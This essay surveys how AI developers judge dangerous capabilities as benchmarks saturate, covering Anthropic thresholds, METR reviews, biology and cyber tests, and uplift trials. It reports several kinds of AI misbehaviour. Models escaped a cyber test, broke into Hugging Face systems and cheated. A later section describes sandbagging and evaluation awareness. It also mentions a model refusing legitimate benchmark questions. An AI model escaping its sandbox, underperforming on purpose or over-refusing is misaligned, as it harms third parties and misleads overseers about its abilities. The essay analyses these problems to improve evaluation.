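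### Was the research threshold crossed in 2026?

Anthropic reworded its thresholds for AI research and novel weapons in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the new research threshold harder to parse but acceptable. He objects to the weapons threshold because it now considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts, not other ways it might help. A developer may have good reasons to clarify a threshold, but if the wording and the models change in the same year, a finding that the threshold is still not crossed doesn't mean quite the same thing as it did before.

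METR reviewed the research section of that report with access to a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A separate METR study estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If 80% of the extra 0.9 came from AI, AI alone raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one.

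Other choices of benchmarks and methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the data may underrate Anthropic's earlier models, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would be another case of score inflation. Estimating how fast AI is accelerating research therefore still depends on benchmarks that models have not saturated.

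Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, four days after METR published the study, and decided that the model did not cross the research threshold. METR (2026) thought the model was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, rejects Anthropic's decision based on METR's estimate. The disagreement is partly about what counts as crossing the threshold. A model can speed up researchers' work dramatically while falling well short of replacing them, so one low score could not have settled the disagreement.

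### Biology tests

Anthropic describes two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the rare experts whose absence limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 and its successors as CB-1 but not CB-2.

The tests relevant to amateurs became saturated first. In a review for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the biology tests of eight developers. Question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Two of the three most common benchmarks were largely saturated by June 2025.

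One of these two, WMDP, consists of multiple-choice questions that Ho and Berg compare to a science quiz. The other, LAB-Bench, includes a section where the model looks for errors that the test's makers added to published protocols. An attacker could look up the correct protocol, so it is hard to say what a high score implies about weapons.

The third, the Virology Capabilities Test, is more relevant because it covers practical knowledge that is hard to find in books. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. Ho and Berg take scores above that level more seriously, but they still hesitate to infer from written answers that a model could help an amateur in a laboratory. The tests barely cover hands-on skill or access to equipment, two obstacles that sceptics emphasise.

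Ho and Berg conclude, as in the worked example, that low scores on these benchmarks would be a good sign but high scores are ambiguous. They still agreed with Anthropic's 2025 decision to adopt stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4, which the company made because it could not clearly rule out the danger.

Developers have not always said what result would change their minds. In an experiment on planning a biological weapon, Anthropic's threshold for significant extra risk with Opus 4 was five times the score of people using only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold was apparently 125%, and Anthropic did not state the maximum score. Stein-Perlman adds that when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it called its version of LAB-Bench saturated and no longer valid for ruling out dangerous capabilities. It then reported the test for the Claude 4 models without repeating the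 warning. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI did not explain why it judged the model to be just short of the company's threshold.

For CB-2, Anthropic relies on exercises in which people with relevant expertise work with the model and others grade the results. Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

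*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the next model probably did not cross CB-2, but notes that the evidence may have come from fewer than ten experts, with only three on chemical weapons. It also suggests that one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, underestimated the model. People had two to three hours, at wages of $150 to $250 an hour, while the model had a million tokens of text, worth $50. The review estimates the human advantage at 2 to 10 times. Its own figures give 6 to 15 times, but the model also had a graphics processor, and including its cost would narrow the gap.

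The exercises for Mythos 5.2 show how such a decision looks in practice. One involved viruses that infect bacteria and another involved rare earths. Mowshowitz quotes these results from Anthropic's system card, the report published with the model:

- In the virus exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. In the other, 14 of 16 said so.

- Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5.

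- No report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

If a working day is eight hours, 15 days is 7.5 times as long as the 16 hours. This is a large speedup, but it depends on the graders' guess about work that nobody did. The low feasibility scores are the best evidence for Anthropic's decision, and they show that this exercise is not yet saturated. Graders also found that the model exaggerated how novel its ideas were. But teams reported trouble with the software and tools around the model, so the second premise of the rule-out is uncertain.

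Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but asks what result would have met that threshold. He also doubts that this method would give advance warning of a model that suddenly overcomes its predecessors' weaknesses. Small improvements from one model to the next make each new decision look easy, even if they add up to a large improvement.

### Cyber tests

Attacks on computer systems are easier to test realistically than weapons, because a tester can build a network and let the model attack it. The public tests still wore out. Mowshowitz noted in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 had saturated Anthropic's cyber tests as well. Armadin, a company that sells simulated attacks by AI, considered public cyber benchmarks useless by late 2025, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. Its own agents had beaten all of them within four weeks, with extra training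 and human help. (Armadin has an obvious interest in saying that the free tests are no good.)

Older benchmarks used staged puzzles or single known flaws. In June 2026, the testing company Irregular released a benchmark that requires longer attacks, including taking control of a computer remotely and reaching a restricted network. Armadin's co-founder David Slater wants tests to also record the cost and effort of an attack. A pass-or-fail test gives the same result for two models that break into a network, even if one does it for $10 and the other for $10,000.

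In July, OpenAI reported that models had escaped from a cyber test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the models used a previously unknown flaw to get onto the internet. They then broke into systems of the AI company Hugging Face and took information that helped them cheat on the test. Any score from that test would be worthless, but breaking into a real company already shows that the models have dangerous cyber capabilities.

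Models' cyber ability is therefore less in doubt than their biological ability. It is now more useful to ask which systems they can attack, and at what cost, than whether they can attack systems at all.

### Rules that refer to benchmarks

A law or policy that lists particular benchmarks can become outdated, much as a statute with an IQ cutoff does when the test's norms age. Akhtar and colleagues warn that officials often can't update such lists as fast as benchmarks saturate. They think the worst case is a saturated benchmark that was never a valid measure, because it gives officials false confidence that they have settled a question about a model's abilities.

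The EU's AI Act avoids part of this problem. Article 51 mentions benchmarks but names none. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and it requires the European Commission to amend that figure and supplement the benchmarks as technology changes. An amount of computation can't saturate, but it can still go out of date, because developers learn to get more ability out of the same computation.

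Axios reported that US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking leading models. Secret tests are harder to train for, but the best models can still saturate them, and outsiders won't know when that has happened.

Anthropic's thresholds describe abilities instead of scores, so they remain meaningful when a test is saturated. However, somebody must judge whether a model has the ability.

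### What developers use instead

Developers and governments have several other sources of evidence. The times and costs for surveys and forecasts in this table are rough estimates.

| Evidence | Time | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Months | High, especially in a laboratory | Describes older models and can miss a real effect |
| Staff survey | Days | A few hours of staff time | Respondents work for the developer |
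| Expert forecast | Weeks | Moderate | Forecasters may lack inside information |
| Outside assessment | Two weeks to three months | Up to several full-time staff | Developer controls access and publication |
| Records of misuse | Continuous, but after the event | Monitoring staff | Undetected misuse doesn't count |

An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without help from an AI model. It directly measures how much the model helps, which can only be inferred from benchmarks, and the results depend greatly on the task. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group succeeded, for example, 54% of the group with the model would have.

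Laboratory work gave a different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with or without AI models. The models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks. A model's ability to write a good protocol evidently doesn't guarantee that a beginner can carry it out.

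A trial can find no significant difference even when AI has a real effect. Suppose that 10% of people would finish the tasks without AI and 20% would finish them with it. A trial with about 76 people in each group would detect that difference only about 40% of the time. The February 2026 trial is good evidence against a huge effect from mid-2025 models, but newer models were already in use when it came out. It also tested novices, so it provides little evidence about CB-2, which concerns the help a model can give a capable team.

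Ho and Berg suggest repeating laboratory trials at intervals, such as every six months, instead of running them for every model. They also point out that a trial can overstate the risk, because its task may be easier than making a weapon and its laboratory may have equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. It can also understate the risk, because a determined attacker may work for much longer than a volunteer.

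A staff survey is the fastest and cheapest option, and the staff know the model well, since Anthropic's researchers had presumably used Opus 4.6 for real work. But they also work for a company that wants to release its models, and they share many impressions. Asking 160 people instead of 16 would reduce random error but not a bias they share.

Forecasters outside the company don't have that conflict of interest, but they usually know less about unreleased models. Their record on benchmark scores is also easier to check than their record on harm. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, included a forecast of model scores that soon turned out to be slightly early. A forecast that a model adds 1% to the risk of a catastrophe may never be checked in this way.

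Outside assessors can combine several kinds of evidence, but a quick assessment allows little independent testing. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR had 10 business days and five tasks, and it states that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold (METR, 2026). For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

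The study of acceleration at Anthropic was much more thorough. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it took 11 weeks and included about 15 interviews with employees. METR's staff time was equal to two and a half full-time people, or about 27 person-weeks in total. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

Even so, readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, one of which partly contradicts Anthropic, so the arrangement is clearly better than a staff survey. Biology received less outside scrutiny. The review of Mythos 5.1 found no sign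 that any third party had checked Anthropic's CB-2 decision.

Records of misuse show what people do with a model. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). These cases show that the concern is real, but not how many others Anthropic missed or whether the model gave the scientists anything they didn't already have. Records of successful misuse would also come too late to serve as a warning of the worst harms.

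### A model that does not try

The third premise of the rule-out, that the model tried, no longer seems safe. Psychologists have long worried about people who fail tests on purpose, such as a death-row prisoner whose life depends on a low IQ score. Barnett and Thiergart warn that an AI system might do the same, which researchers call sandbagging. For example, a model could recognise a test of hacking and deliberately do badly on it, which would lead its developer to choose security measures that are too weak.

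Testers can look for sandbagging by giving a model matched tasks that differ only in their stated purpose. For example, a model might complete 30% of a set of coding tasks when the tester presents them as ordinary work, but 20% when they are presented as a test of dangerous abilities.

A difference of that size could easily lead evaluators to wrongly rule out a dangerous capability. If the threshold for concern were 25%, the same model would fall below it in one version and above it in the other.

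A model might well do poorly on a test of weapons knowledge because it has ethical doubts about weapons, rather than because it plans to hide dangerous abilities. That motive would be less alarming, but the test result would be just as inaccurate.

Comparing matched tasks reveals when a model holds back more under one description than another, but not when it holds back equally under both. Barnett and Thiergart discuss a stronger check, which is to train the model on the tested skill and see whether its score jumps. This works where people can supply good examples, but they can't write examples of an attack that no one has thought of.

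Models increasingly act on the belief that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that signals inside the model linked this belief to a concrete choice in 43% of Anthropic's automated behaviour audits of Mythos 5.2 and 32% of those of Opus 5. These audits examine conduct rather than ability, and Anthropic doesn't estimate which way the belief changed the model's behaviour. The figures therefore don't show that models underperform on capability tests, but they are a reason to check whether they do.

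### What to do if no old benchmark can rule out danger

An early 2026 forecast was that, if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier would be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in leading models. By November 2026 this was not yet true of every test. For instance, feasibility scores in Anthropic's biology exercise were still low, though it uses human graders and is not an automated benchmark.

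Mowshowitz, writing about Opus 4.6, argued that when a model passes every test for a property, one should either presume it has the property or admit that the tests weren't good enough. The two replies to the forecast correspond to these options.

The first option is to build better tests. The forecast covers only benchmarks that exist by the end of 2026, so it doesn't exclude a good one from 2027. METR's suite of November 2026 shows that longer tasks can restore some headroom. But such tasks take a long time to make. The human baselines alone take thousands of hours of work, and the next models may saturate the tasks soon after release. Even with unlimited money, a perfect test could not rule out a dangerous capability that a model really has.

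The second reply is to assume the capability and rely on safeguards, as Anthropic already does in part. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model, and that safeguards for biology and cybersecurity let the company offer Fable to everyone. Only approved organisations get Mythos. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic introduced protective measures against novel weapons for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 without judging that they had crossed CB-2. It proposes warning levels between the thresholds, based on which obstacles to making a weapon the model has reduced.

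Assuming the worst has drawbacks. Safeguards also block legitimate work. Fable 5, for example, refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam. Safeguards do nothing once somebody has stolen the model or a developer has published it for anyone to download and modify. They also need to be tested, and Anthropic is working with Amazon, Google and Microsoft on a benchmark for how much damage a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, could do. Concluding that a safeguard works because testers failed to break it is another rule-out. It relies on the same premises about effort and skill, but now the testers must have tried hard enough.

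The second reply looks better for biological weapons, because a developer can restrict a fairly narrow set of topics and wrongly ruling out the capability could be catastrophic. It works less well for automated AI research, where the main user is the developer itself, which wants the model to be good at that work. Filters on public access don't prevent a company from speeding up its own research, so better tests and outside assessors with real access matter most there.
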